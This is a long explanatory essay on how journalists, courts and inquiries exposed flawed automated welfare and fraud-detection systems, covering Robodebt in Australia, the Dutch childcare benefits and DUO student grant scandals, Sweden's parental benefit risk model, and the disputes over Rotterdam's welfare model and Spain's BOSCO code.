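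The department handed over the 2014 advice on March 1, after a further request, with the untrue explanation that the human services department had since changed its plans to deal with the concerns. The Ombudsman's report in April criticized technical faults but said that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. One former official agreed that his colleagues "effectively co-wrote" the report, according to InDaily's *Robodebt officials 'co-wrote' Ombudsman's report* (2022). The inquiry should have backed up the reporting, but for years ministers cited it as their main defense against reporters, academics and a Senate committee that had made findings against the scheme.

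Other warnings had no effect because nobody outside government saw them. On March 8, 2017, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, ruled that averaging was not enough to prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish first-level decisions like this one. The department corrected individual debts after such rulings but continued the scheme, and it didn't appeal, though an appeal could have settled the question for everyone. The consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers nearly finished a critical report that year, but the human services department's head, Kathryn Campbell, decided not to take delivery of it. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, and the social services department never had the draft finalized.

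### The court cases that ended averaging

Two people with Robodebts, Masterton and Amato, brought cases in the Federal Court in 2019. In March, government lawyers advised that averaged tax data couldn't prove Masterton's debt. The department first did what it usually did, recalculating the debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. It also followed the lawyers' suggestion to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who advised in September that averaged tax data couldn't prove a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady.

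The government settled Amato's case because of that advice, and the court declared that averaged income data wasn't enough to establish a debt. On November 19, 2019, shortly before the settlement became formal, Robert announced that the government would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. He later claimed credit for acting quickly, but the Royal Commission found that Renée Leon, who by then headed the department, had taken the first steps. A survey of 61 cancelled systems, discussed later, includes Robodebt.

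### Refunds, settlements and the corruption inquiry

Robodebt's victims got far more redress than people in most other cases. Nearly all of it came through one class action, which began on the day of Robert's announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of the case. The government then promised to refund averaged debts and cancel the unpaid ones. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 people. A first settlement, approved in June 2021, added A$112 million in interest and legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

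The Royal Commission made a larger claim possible. A new government set it up in August 2022, and it obtained more than 958,000 documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported an allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was lawful. Two claimants sought to reopen the first settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Beach approved the deal on June 23, 2026. Legal and administrative costs could bring the total to A$548.5 million.

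Claimants who paid money toward an averaged debt can take a fixed A$1,750. Those who paid nothing can get A$1,000 if they show the debt harmed them. Anyone in either group can instead seek a larger sum by proving specific losses or psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people whose mental health suffered after a debt contributed to the death of someone close to them. People who received a letter and supplied their own payslips get nothing if the resulting debt didn't rely on averaging. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to run from October 2026 to March 2027 and the individual ones to start in mid-2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

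According to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people registered for the settlement, less than a third of those with unlawful debts. The article puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Most of that is money the government had no right to claim.

The Royal Commission referred Morrison and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. In findings published on March 11, the NACC (2026) concluded that Mark Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading the social services department while officials prepared the 2015 proposal, and that Wilson had done so by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison. The NACC didn't refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions in its inquiry aren't admissible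 in a criminal trial. It made no recommendations and said that the government had already carried out the relevant ones from the Royal Commission.

### What the reporting contributed

The press coverage came close to exposing the legal problem within weeks. On January 6, 2017, at the height of the coverage, Jackson, then acting head of the human services department, asked for legal advice on averaging. The department had not previously obtained any on how Robodebt used it. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had work on the advice stopped because she worried that the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful.

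Publicity also helped to create a group of claimants and a political issue. The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal* reports that Andrew Grech, the class action's lead lawyer, said the case would never have succeeded without the victims who came forward to tell their stories. Grech didn't directly credit journalists, and the strongest evidence for the second settlement came from government files. But Tudge's office worked hard to stop the stories, so it evidently thought they mattered.

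Each story proved that one debt was wrong, so the department could correct that debt and insist that the rest were sound. It handled tribunal rulings the same way. Reporters could explain why averaging was unreliable, but they couldn't show that the government's own lawyers had doubted its legality since 2014. Ministers also had a budget that counted on the savings, and the people best placed to contradict them had seen a critic's private information made public. The lawsuits succeeded because they forced the government to ask its senior lawyer whether averaging was legal, which officials had avoided doing for years.

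The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended letting independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. That would help with a secret formula like the one in COMPAS, but it probably wouldn't have saved Robodebt's victims much time, because ACOSS had worked out the flaw by December 2016. The commission also recommended publishing the tribunal's significant first-level decisions on benefits, which might have done more. Reporters would then have had a legal ruling against income averaging in March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman's report appeared.

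## Dutch childcare benefits and student grants

The Netherlands had a scandal similar to Robodebt. For years its tax authority forced parents to repay childcare benefits they were entitled to, and no minister conceded this until 2019, after a lawyer, two reporters and two members of parliament had pressed the issue. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. In June 2023, reporters published evidence that most students accused of fraud by DUO, the agency that pays student grants, came from migrant families. This time the minister stopped the agency from using its risk score within weeks.

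### How a small shortfall cost a year's benefit

Working parents in the Netherlands can get a benefit that covers part of their childcare bill. The tax authority pays it in monthly advances, based on what parents expect to earn and spend, and settles the account after the year ends. Until late 2019, a parent who couldn't prove she had paid the rest of the bill in full could lose the whole benefit for that year.

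Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,800 and the parent owes €1,200. If she is missing receipts for €200 of her share, the authority reclaims all €10,800. After three such years, she owes the authority €32,400. The authority argued that the law gave it no discretion, and the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, agreed until October 2019.

Some parents couldn't pay in installments because the authority refused payment plans to anyone it judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence. It wrongly applied that label to some people whose debts were otherwise correct, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to the lower house of parliament from Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge of compensation.

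From 2013, a machine-learning model scored applications for risk, and staff reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. According to DutchNews (2021), researchers at Amnesty International found that the model used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave non-citizens higher scores. COMPAS, by contrast, had no question about race.

The model caused only part of the harm, though. The authority also had an anti-fraud team that looked for dishonest childminding agencies and could stop payments to the customers of any agency it suspected. The recovery rule ruined parents regardless of how they came under review, so even with a perfectly fair risk score, some would still have ended up deep in debt over a missing receipt.

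### From one childminding agency to a government's resignation

In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticized the authority's harsh treatment of 232 families, whose benefits the authority had stopped because of suspicions about their childminding agency. In March of that year Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's legal advisers, had written in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Managers set the memo aside, and parliament didn't learn of it until 2020. Palmen now runs the compensation program.

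Around this time Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL Nieuws began looking into the parents' cases, and from September 2018 their stories made the affair national news. Two members of parliament also pursued it, Renske Leijten of the opposition Socialist Party and Pieter Omtzigt of the Christian Democrats, who were in the government. The reporters relied on parents, leaked documents and sources inside the authority, while the MPs could ask questions that ministers are constitutionally required to answer. Answers that contradicted the documents led to further stories and questions.

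In 2019 Menno Snel, the state secretary responsible, admitted that the authority had wronged the families, and an advisory committee called its approach institutionally biased. That December, parents who had asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. Snel resigned the same month.

A parliamentary inquiry then questioned ministers and officials under oath and published its findings on December 17, 2020, as *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"). The committee blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament for passing the strict law, and judges for upholding it. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on January 15, 2021. The resignation had less political effect than it might seem, because an election was already due in two months, Rutte's party won it, and he led the next government.

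The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for using nationality data, including in the risk model. In April 2022 it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Both fines moved money from one part of the state to another. The tax authority had removed nationality from the model in October 2018 and later stopped using the model.

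The press shares the credit with the ombudsman, whose report came before the main stories, and with the parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, who had been fighting the authority since 2014. But the ombudsman's findings were public for nearly two years before a minister conceded much, and Palmen's memo shows that officials could have the right answer in writing and carry on. As in Australia, the government had good advice early and ignored it, and the reporters and the two MPs made that steadily harder to do.

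### Compensation five years on

Days after the inquiry published its findings, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognized as a victim. More than 69,000 people applied. By the end of 2025 the government had recognized 43,753 victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), which contains Palmen's answers to MPs' questions that March. About 60 percent of those who completed a full assessment received exactly €30,000, and the average was about €40,400.

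Flat payments were delayed because the government first had to decide who qualified. Its initial check missed 14,805 parents, about a third of all victims, whom the full assessment later accepted. Judges ordered the compensation agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it missed the deadline 14,083 times.

By the end of 2025, the basic payments had cost about €1.7 billion and the whole operation had cost €6.9 billion. The government has budgeted €11.3 billion. The larger figures also include debt relief, help for children and former partners, and the cost of running the program.

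Parents who lost more than the basic payment covers, for instance because their health suffered, can claim further damages. About 19,000 had applied by March 2026, and the government had settled with 3,300 of them. Some 9,000 were waiting for a committee that calculates actual losses. It can handle about 900 people a year, so the last in line faced a wait of about ten years.

Palmen now steers parents toward two faster routes that offer standard amounts. One is a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, where parents tell their story before anyone estimates the damage. The other is a government website that can produce an offer within a month. Four in five parents choose the foundation, although it takes about three months, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). In September it was settling about 300 claims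 a month and needed to settle at least 675 for the government to meet its target of the end of 2027. By October the government was expected to miss that target, and Palmen put the cost of a year's delay at about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

Both fast routes largely assume that the wrongful debt caused the parent's other troubles. A parent who wants an exact calculation has to show that this link is plausible, gives up the standard offer, and will probably get less. The assumption is generous, and it means some people are paid too much. Hart van Nederland reported that thousands of parents received compensation they weren't entitled to and won't have to pay it back.

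Paying compensation is arguably the easier part of redress. The authorities took some victims' children into care, and the government had promised to review those cases. In September 2026 families learned that the review was not going ahead for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). On November 25 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. If other courts follow, many more people could have a claim.

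### How DUO picked students to investigate

Dutch students who have left home get a larger grant than those who live with their parents. The difference was almost €200 a month in 2023, so students could gain by registering at a friend's or an aunt's address while still living with their parents. From 2012, DUO used a risk score to decide whom to check, based mainly on age, type of education, and distance from the parents' home. Advalvas' *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* gives the example of an 18-year-old vocational student living around the corner from her parents, who was more likely to be checked than a 22-year-old at a university across the country.

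The score had some logic, since somebody who only pretends to have moved out may well pick an address nearby. But the agency based it on its investigators' experience and never properly evaluated it, according to DutchNews' *Student finance group Duo did discriminate in fraud probes* (2024). A spokesperson told reporters that staff had discussed how the policy was working but hadn't written anything down.

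After the scoring, DUO's staff reviewed the students by hand, looking at social media and at who else lived at the address, and sent inspectors to the ones they still suspected. If nobody was home, the inspectors could ask the neighbors. DUO only had to show that fraud was plausible, but the student needed hard evidence to refute it.

Erasmus Magazine's *DUO fraud investigators mostly catch students with migration background*, one of the articles that broke the story, describes how a fraud check affected Amir, a student who lived with his uncle and aunt. Inspectors came six times, always between nine and five, when he was out. Two neighbors said that no student lived there, and DUO demanded more than €2,000 back and fined him €1,000. One neighbor later said in a statement that she had given wrong information because of the language barrier. A judge saw no reason to doubt her first account,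 and Amir lost the case and a later appeal.

Between 2012 and 2023, inspectors visited almost 27,000 students, and DUO accused almost 10,000 of them of fraud. This rate of about 37 percent measures how often DUO's own procedure confirmed its suspicions, not how many of the students had committed fraud, and it includes the accusation against Amir.

### The survey of lawyers

The reporters came from the investigative platform Investico, the public broadcaster's NOS op 3, and the Higher Education Press Agency (HOP), which supplies university news sites. *Trouw* published the results with them on June 21, 2023. They suspected that DUO was singling out students from migrant families, but DUO didn't record where students' families came from, so a records request for that data would have turned up nothing. DUO cited the missing data as proof that it couldn't be discriminating.

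The reporters called 70 lawyers who had opposed DUO in court over the previous decade and asked how many grant cases each had handled and how many of those clients had a migration background. The 32 who shared figures had handled 376 cases, and in 367 of them, or 98 percent, the student had a migration background. The reporters also found that DUO was losing about a quarter of its court cases over these grants.

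The 98 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. More than half of the lawyers on the list gave no figures, and those with the most lopsided caseloads may have been the most willing to answer. The lawyers also judged their clients' backgrounds themselves, with no common definition. The cases of those who gave figures made up about a quarter of the 1,463 that reached the courts in that decade. If none of the other 1,087 had involved a student with a migration background, the true share would have been 25 percent. That is very unlikely, but the survey can't rule it out.

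The court cases also don't represent everyone DUO accused. At most about one accused student in seven went to court, and students who were sure of their innocence, or who knew a lawyer through family or friends, may have been more likely to go. The survey's 98 percent also couldn't be compared with anything, because nobody knew how many of the students DUO checked came from migrant families. And because the survey covered only the end of a long process, the imbalance could have come from the score, the hand selection, the home visits, the talks with neighbors or the decision to sue. The reporters had shown that something was probably wrong, but only people at DUO and the national statistics office could find out exactly what.

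### The minister's order and the later proof

A DUO manager told the reporters that after the childcare scandal "the approach has been tested, but no changes were necessary." The government was planning to raise the number of home visits to 4,000 a year because the basic grant was about to return for university students.

Within weeks of the findings, the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, ordered the fraud system put on hold and announced a far-reaching investigation, according to DutchNews' *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling*. DUO had denied ever receiving a warning, but NOS found at least three. In one case, a student noticed that DUO had sent the same accusing email to 29 others, most of them from ethnic minorities. His lawyer asked for the risk profile and never got it. Another student had filed a discrimination complaint in 2021, and DUO phoned him to apologize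 only after NOS had called.

Dijkgraaf replaced the score with a random sample in which every student had the same chance of being checked. Random checks also make it possible to test a score, as the control group does for the British advances model.

On March 1, 2024, the consultancy PwC confirmed that DUO had indirectly discriminated, meaning that its criteria looked neutral but put one group at a disadvantage. Dijkgraaf apologized the same day. PwC also found that DUO knew in 2010, during the pilots, that its staff were mainly picking vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name," but nobody adjusted the model, according to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. PwC didn't look at individual cases, and Dijkgraaf said he had no indication yet that DUO had wrongly reclaimed anyone's grant.

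The hard numbers came in May. DUO had also hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that examines algorithms. Statistics Netherlands, which holds data on people's origins, gave Algorithm Audit group-level figures for five years between 2014 and 2022, which separate the stages of the process:

- The score was twice as likely to rate students with a non-European migration background as high risk as it was students of Dutch descent.
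- When staff selected by hand, they picked students with a migration background for a home visit 6.2 times as often as other students.
- Even among students with a low risk score, staff were 1.8 times as likely to visit those with a migration background.

The score contributed to this because students from these families tend to live closer to their parents after they move out. Since the gap was larger at the next stage, DUO would have kept discriminating if it had only replaced the algorithm. Statistics Netherlands pointed out that the larger gap doesn't prove that the staff were prejudiced. For example, DUO's instructions left out student housing, which can tilt the selection toward students who live with relatives.

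The figures measure whom DUO selected, so they don't show how many of the visited students were innocent. Different rates of cheating between groups might explain some of the gap, as with COMPAS, but DUO's own fraud findings were too unreliable to support that explanation.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a tool that might have caught the problem earlier. The tool looks for clusters of people whom a system treats unusually, without using demographic data. On DUO's data it picked out vocational students and students living near their parents, and aggregate data from Statistics Netherlands then linked both traits to a non-European background. So an agency that doesn't record ethnicity could still run this check. The test was easier than it would be in practice, though, because the problem was already known.

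### Repaying the students

Dijkgraaf's successor, Eppo Bruins, decided in late 2024 to refund everyone whom DUO had fined or made to repay a grant since 2012, about 10,000 people. He set aside €61 million, with €47 million for the students and the rest for running the scheme. A court ruling had left him little choice. The court found that DUO had obtained its evidence against one student unlawfully, so others could expect to win too, according to Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks*. The woman in that case was also a victim of the childcare benefits scandal.

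Only 23 students had asked for a review by then. If Bruins had left it to people to challenge their own decisions, as Britain did when it repaired Universal Credit, most of the 10,000 would probably have received nothing. He accepted that the refunds would also go to some students who had cheated.

In April 2026 a third minister, Rianne Letschert, accepted that the state was liable for the harm to the students and added a compensation scheme. The 10,000 students can receive €2,000 each. Another 12,000 whom inspectors visited without financial consequences can receive €500. About 1,000 students from the pilots between 2009 and 2012 may also qualify, but DUO has poor records of them and they have to come forward themselves. Anyone who thinks the flat sum is too low can ask for an individual assessment, so the process may run until 2030, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated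 against*.

The new scheme costs €80 million, half of it for administration. If everyone took the flat offer, the students would receive about €26 million. The two schemes together will cost €141 million. By mid-2023 DUO had demanded about €21 million in fines and repayments, by the reporters' count. That count may be too low, given the €47 million set aside for refunds, but the checks will still cost far more to undo than they brought in. DUO had defended the checks by citing their deterrent effect.

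### Why the second case moved faster

Parents waited nearly two years after the ombudsman's report for a state secretary to concede that the authority had wronged them, while students received a full apology about eight months after the first article. One difference is that Dijkgraaf gave the order to stop before he had proof. The survey of lawyers would have been easy to criticize, and a minister who wanted to delay could have asked for better data first.

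Dijkgraaf, however, knew what playing for time had led to in the childcare benefits scandal. He sat in the government that Rutte formed after resigning over it, and the reporters brought it up repeatedly in their article. The minister, MPs and voters had already learned that an agency could be wrong about thousands of people and still win in court. DUO had not, and its manager thought the lesson had no bearing on her work. The earlier scandal probably mattered more than anything else to the outcome in 2023, although nobody can test this.

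Dijkgraaf could also stop the score without stopping anything else. DUO kept paying grants, and a random draw replaced the score. Scrapping the childcare risk model, by contrast, would not have stopped the recoveries, because parents' debts came from a law, the authority's reading of it and years of court rulings. DUO's score was easy to understand, too. It used only three criteria, whereas Lighthouse Reports explained that reporters needed access to Rotterdam's entire welfare model to trace how it scored people.

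DUO also had a short list of people to repay and knew how much it had fined each of them, so Bruins could offer refunds without requiring proof. The childcare program had to sort 69,000 applications and pay each victim at least €30,000. But students' claims for stress or lost opportunities are as slow to resolve as the parents' cases, and the last of them may finish three years after the childcare program's official deadline.

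Risk profiling itself may return. Bruins wanted a new anti-fraud system with "trust in citizens" as one of its principles, and Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) describes plans to reintroduce risk profiling. In June 2026 a state commission on discrimination, set up after the childcare scandal, advised the government to stop all data-driven profiling in public services and cited DUO as an example, according to Advalvas' *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude* (2026). Following that advice would rule out untested scores like DUO's, as well as any score that an agency had checked against a random sample and found to be fair.

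## Sweden's fraud score for parents' benefits

The Dutch reporters had to estimate DUO's bias from lawyers' caseloads because DUO had no data on where its students' families came from. In Sweden the data existed, but Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, refused to release it. The agency used machine learning to pick out parents for fraud investigations and kept almost everything about the system secret. In November 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published evidence that the model discriminated against women and several other groups. The agency withdrew it the next summer, during an inquiry by the data protection authority, which then closed the case without deciding whether the model had been legal.

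### A score for parents of sick children

Swedish parents who stay home from work with a sick child can claim temporary parental benefit. The country's welfare authority introduced its scoring system in 2013, and a high enough score automatically triggered an investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*.

The parents with the highest scores went to investigators who look for deliberate fraud. These investigators have extensive powers and work in a part of the office that is closed to other staff. An investigation could delay the benefit, and some parents couldn't pay for essentials in the meantime. Lighthouse Reports (2024) found that the parents had no idea an algorithm had picked them.

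Swedish authorities had doubts about the system long before the reporters did. In 2016 the country's Integrity Committee called the practice "citizen profiling" and warned of extreme risks to privacy. In 2018 the ISF, an independent body that supervises the agency, concluded that the parental benefit model didn't treat applicants equally. The agency rejected the finding and disputed whether the ISF had used accepted tests. In 2020 the agency's own data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal.

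### How the reporters got the data

Lighthouse sent its first records request in October 2021, and the agency refused it. Over the next three years the reporters sent dozens more and went to court twice. The agency wouldn't say how many people the model had flagged or whether it had been trained on random samples, arguing that fraudsters could use the information. As a test, the reporters asked for figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it refused those too. A senior official wrote "let's hope we are done with him!" about one of the reporters in an email that the reporter also received.

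The worry about fraudsters is a fair reason to withhold the model's inputs or the score that triggers an investigation, but not the error rates for women and men, which fraudsters can't use to avoid detection.

The reporters eventually asked the ISF for the data behind its 2018 report, and the ISF released the same dataset that the agency had refused to hand over.

The dataset covers 6,129 people whose claims the agency investigated in 2017 and records whether investigators found a mistake. The model chose 5,082 of them, and the agency drew the other 1,047 at random. The random cases serve as a control group, like the one for the British advances model, and show how common mistakes were in each group of people.

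### Whom the model flagged

Lighthouse Reports compared groups by sex, foreign background, education and income. In Swedish statistics, people have a foreign background if they or both their parents were born abroad. In the table, a ratio of 2 means the first group's figure is twice the second's.

| Groups compared | Chance of being flagged | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | over 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
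| Foreign and Swedish background | almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Without and with a university degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below and above the median | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

The evidence is strongest for women. The model flagged women without mistakes 1.7 times as often as men without mistakes, and its flags were slightly less reliable for women. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men. Fairness measures conflict only when base rates differ, as the COMPAS dispute showed, so the agency couldn't argue that equal precision required unequal false positive rates. The sample included only about 460 men and 590 women, too few to rule out a small difference in mistakes, but a difference big enough to justify flagging women one and a half times as often would probably have shown up.

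The results for people of foreign background are more ambiguous. Those without mistakes were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as others without mistakes, but a flag was also 1.2 times as likely to be correct for this group. Multiplying the chance of a flag by its precision gives about three times as many real mistakes found per applicant among people of foreign background as among others. A defender of the model could conclude that it was right to flag this group more often.

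The random sample weakens that defense. People of foreign background, women, people without degrees and people on low incomes each made up a larger share of those the model caught than of all those who made mistakes. The model therefore missed many mistakes by people outside these groups, such as men and high earners.

The ratios also don't show how rarely the model flagged anyone. About 978,000 people applied for the benefit in 2017. If the model scored all of them, as the reporters assumed, it flagged roughly one in 190, and a woman who had made no mistake had well under a 1 percent chance of being flagged. In Broward County, COMPAS flagged nearly half of the Black defendants who didn't reoffend. The Swedish disparity affected a much smaller share of the people scored, although the consequences could be serious for those flagged.

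### Why the model passed the agency's fairness test

After the ISF's report, the agency designed a fairness test of its own, which the reporters obtained through a records request. It has up to three steps:

1. For each group, the agency compares its share of a random sample with its share of the people the model flags. The group fails if its share doubles, halves, or changes by more than 30 percentage points.
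2. For groups that fail step 1, the agency compares their share of flagged people with their share of correct flags. A difference of more than 10 percentage points is a failure.
3. If a group fails both steps, a unit in the legal department decides whether the agency can use the model anyway.

The reporters ran the 2017 data through the first two steps. Only people with a university degree failed step 1, because their share had halved. They passed step 2, so the agency would have had no reason to change the model.

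The limits in step 1 are very loose. Men made up about 44 percent of the random sample, so the model could flag 78 women for every 22 men before men's share halved. About two-thirds of the people it flagged were women, well short of the limit.

Measuring a group's share also makes a disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose 20 percent of applicants belong to a group that the model flags for investigation at 2.5 times the rate of everyone else. That group will make up about 38 percent of flagged people, which is less than double its share of applicants, so the model passes.

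Step 2 is a version of the precision test. It covers only people the model flagged, so it can't detect whether the model misses mistakes in other groups. The agency also skips this step for any group that passes step 1, and it doesn't check combinations of traits, such as women of foreign background. The agency confirmed in an interview that it uses the test, but wouldn't say how often or with what results.

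### "A human always decides"

The agency didn't dispute the reporters' findings or method. Anders Viseth, who oversaw the algorithm, argued that an investigation doesn't put anyone at a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. The agency also said that its models were more accurate than random selection and that banks and insurers use similar checks.

Human review protects some people, because an investigator who finds no mistake can approve the payment. The agency told Computer Weekly in 2024 that everyone entitled to the benefit would receive it. But the parent still has to go through the investigation and wait for the money. Investigators also review only the cases the model selects, so even a careful one can't make up for the wealthy men it doesn't flag. When the reporters asked why the agency had a fairness test if investigations did no harm, it said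 only that the test was "appropriate."

Its other main argument was the scale of the fraud. The agency estimated that it wrongly paid out 1.3 billion kronor (€113 million) in temporary parental benefit each year, of which 800 million went to parents who cheated. It based this on a random sample of applications, 20.2 percent of which included at least one wrongly paid day. Caseworkers didn't check whether those mistakes were deliberate. Instead, the agency counted any application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud.

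By that definition, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent. With a four-day cutoff, the share would have been just over 6 percent. The agency refused to explain why it chose two days, again saying the answer might help fraudsters. This made it hard to check the estimate that the agency used to justify its secrecy.

Court figures suggest proven fraud is much rarer. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 suspected cases in this benefit and referred 1,686 to the police. The next year prosecutors reported the outcomes of 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. These figures probably understate the amount of fraud because it is hard to prove in court, but they don't support an estimate that assumes intent.

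The reporters' data were seven years old when they published, and the agency refused to release anything newer, so the model might have improved since. The ISF had split the data by one trait at a time, in versions that nobody could combine, so the reporters couldn't tell whether low-paid women of foreign background fared worse than the separate ratios suggest, or whether the gap for women partly reflected their lower pay. Without the code or the inputs, they also couldn't say what in the model caused the gaps.

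### Withdrawal during the inquiry

The reporters published on November 27, 2024. Amnesty International called for the agency to stop using the system immediately, and the agency replied that it fully complied with Swedish law. Six months later, Försäkringskassan (2025) reported to the government on its work with AI. It still listed its risk profiles as in use, including some built with machine learning, and called them an effective tool against benefit crime. The agency also acknowledged that AI can discriminate, and that a lack of transparency can make it harder for the public to exercise its democratic rights. Viseth had told the reporters that he didn't think the agency needed to be more open.

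On June 19, 2025, the data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry. Its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), cites the Lighthouse article among the reasons and includes a copy. IMY asked what personal data the agency used, whether it used AI, and whether it had assessed the risks to people's privacy. IMY set a deadline of August 22 and warned that it could issue a reprimand, order changes or impose a fine.

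In an answer that arrived on September 5, the agency said it had used a machine-learning risk profile but had withdrawn it just over a month earlier and had no current plans to use it again. IMY closed the case on November 18. Its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) explains that the practice IMY meant to examine had ended, so there was no reason to investigate further.

The agency gave Computer Weekly a different reason for the withdrawal, saying it had stopped using the profile so that it could assess whether the profile complied with the EU's AI Act. The act sets strict rules for public authorities that use AI to decide on benefits. The agency didn't plan to bring the profile back because employers now report employees' absences, which should allow fairly accurate checks.

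The AI Act may well have been a reason, but the timing points to IMY's inquiry. The Act had been in force for about a year, and the agency's May report discussed the Act's requirements without announcing an end to any risk profile. The agency withdrew the model about six weeks after IMY's letter. Both may have contributed, since a regulator's request for a risk assessment could lead an agency's lawyers to check for other legal problems. IMY cited the article, so the reporting probably caused the withdrawal indirectly. It wasn't enough by itself, because the agency kept using the model for eight months after publication.

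IMY closed its inquiry without ruling on the agency's model. It had asked only about current practice, so nobody examined the 12 years the agency had spent scoring parents. The decision did not address compensation or a review of past investigations, and parents who never knew that a model had flagged them are unlikely to ask for either. It also gave other agencies no guidance on how large a disparity is unlawful. An agency in a similar position could reasonably conclude that withdrawing a model before a ruling will end an inquiry.

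### Plans for new risk scoring

The outcome counts as a suspension and covers only one benefit. In June 2026, Försäkringskassan's *Rätt från början och en återbetalningsverksamhet i balans* (2026) reported that the agency had introduced selection profiles in sickness compensation to find recipients who work more than the rules allow. The agency was also studying whether sickness benefit needed new risk profiles, with a report due on November 2. These profiles may use simple rules rather than machine learning.

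For parents' benefits, the agency was still developing the checks against employers' absence data almost a year after it withdrew the model. In 2024 it also began using a much simpler method, public information campaigns about periods of extra checks on temporary parental benefit, and it reports that the share of applications with mistakes has since fallen.

A government-appointed inquiry proposed in 2025 to give the agency more scope to use personal data for analysis and for choosing whom to check. It also proposed keeping the methods, models and risk factors secret wherever disclosure could undermine the checks. In February 2026, Sweden's human rights institute opposed the plan for data analysis and selection. Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter's *Remissvar över betänkandet Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro* (2026) argues that the inquiry hadn't properly analyzed the risk of discrimination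 and had left the agencies to deal with it. The institute found it remarkable that the inquiry didn't discuss earlier experience with AI in social insurance, such as the withdrawn model. If the proposal becomes law, the agency will have a firmer legal basis for refusing requests like Lighthouse's. The ISF's data might also become harder to get.

### Rotterdam's model and Spain's source code

Lighthouse had the opposite problem in Rotterdam, where it got the welfare model but no data on whether the people the model flagged had broken any rules. The city first gave the reporters its code, a list of the inputs, its own evaluations and its data scientists' handbook. It added the trained model, the file that calculates the scores, only when it faced possible court action, according to Lighthouse Reports (2023). The negotiations took a year, according to The Markup.

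With a working model, the reporters could change one detail about a person, such as whether she had children, and see how much her score moved. They could not do this in Sweden, where they knew that the model flagged too many women but not why. Some of Rotterdam's inputs were very personal, such as the length of someone's last romantic relationship. Experts told Lighthouse that even with all this data, the model did little better than picking people at random.

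Rotterdam also had less to lose than the Swedish agency, because it had paused the model in 2021. According to the reporters' own story with *WIRED*, on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website, it did so after government-backed outside auditors found that residents couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results.

In Spain, the nonprofit newsroom Civio went to court for the source code of BOSCO, a government program that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio reported in 2019 that BOSCO was denying the discount to people who were entitled to it, as Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* recounts. Civio wanted the code to check for other errors.

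Civio had first asked for the code in 2018. In February 2019 Spain's Transparency Council, which rules on refused records requests, granted it documents about the program but not the code, according to Wisner Glusko's *The Impact of the Bosco Case*. Civio lost in court in 2022 and again on appeal in 2024. The second ruling relied on a claim in a government report that anyone with the code could attack the system, mine cryptocurrency on it or reach the tax agency's data, according to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024).

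The Supreme Court overturned that ruling on September 11, 2025, and ordered the government to hand over the code. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1119/2025* (2025) treats access to public information as a constitutional right enforceable against the authorities. The court didn't accept intellectual property and security as automatic grounds for refusal, and it recognized Civio's role as a public watchdog. The judgment could therefore help others who ask how a public algorithm in Spain works, whereas the ISF's release gave Lighthouse one dataset and no legal precedent.

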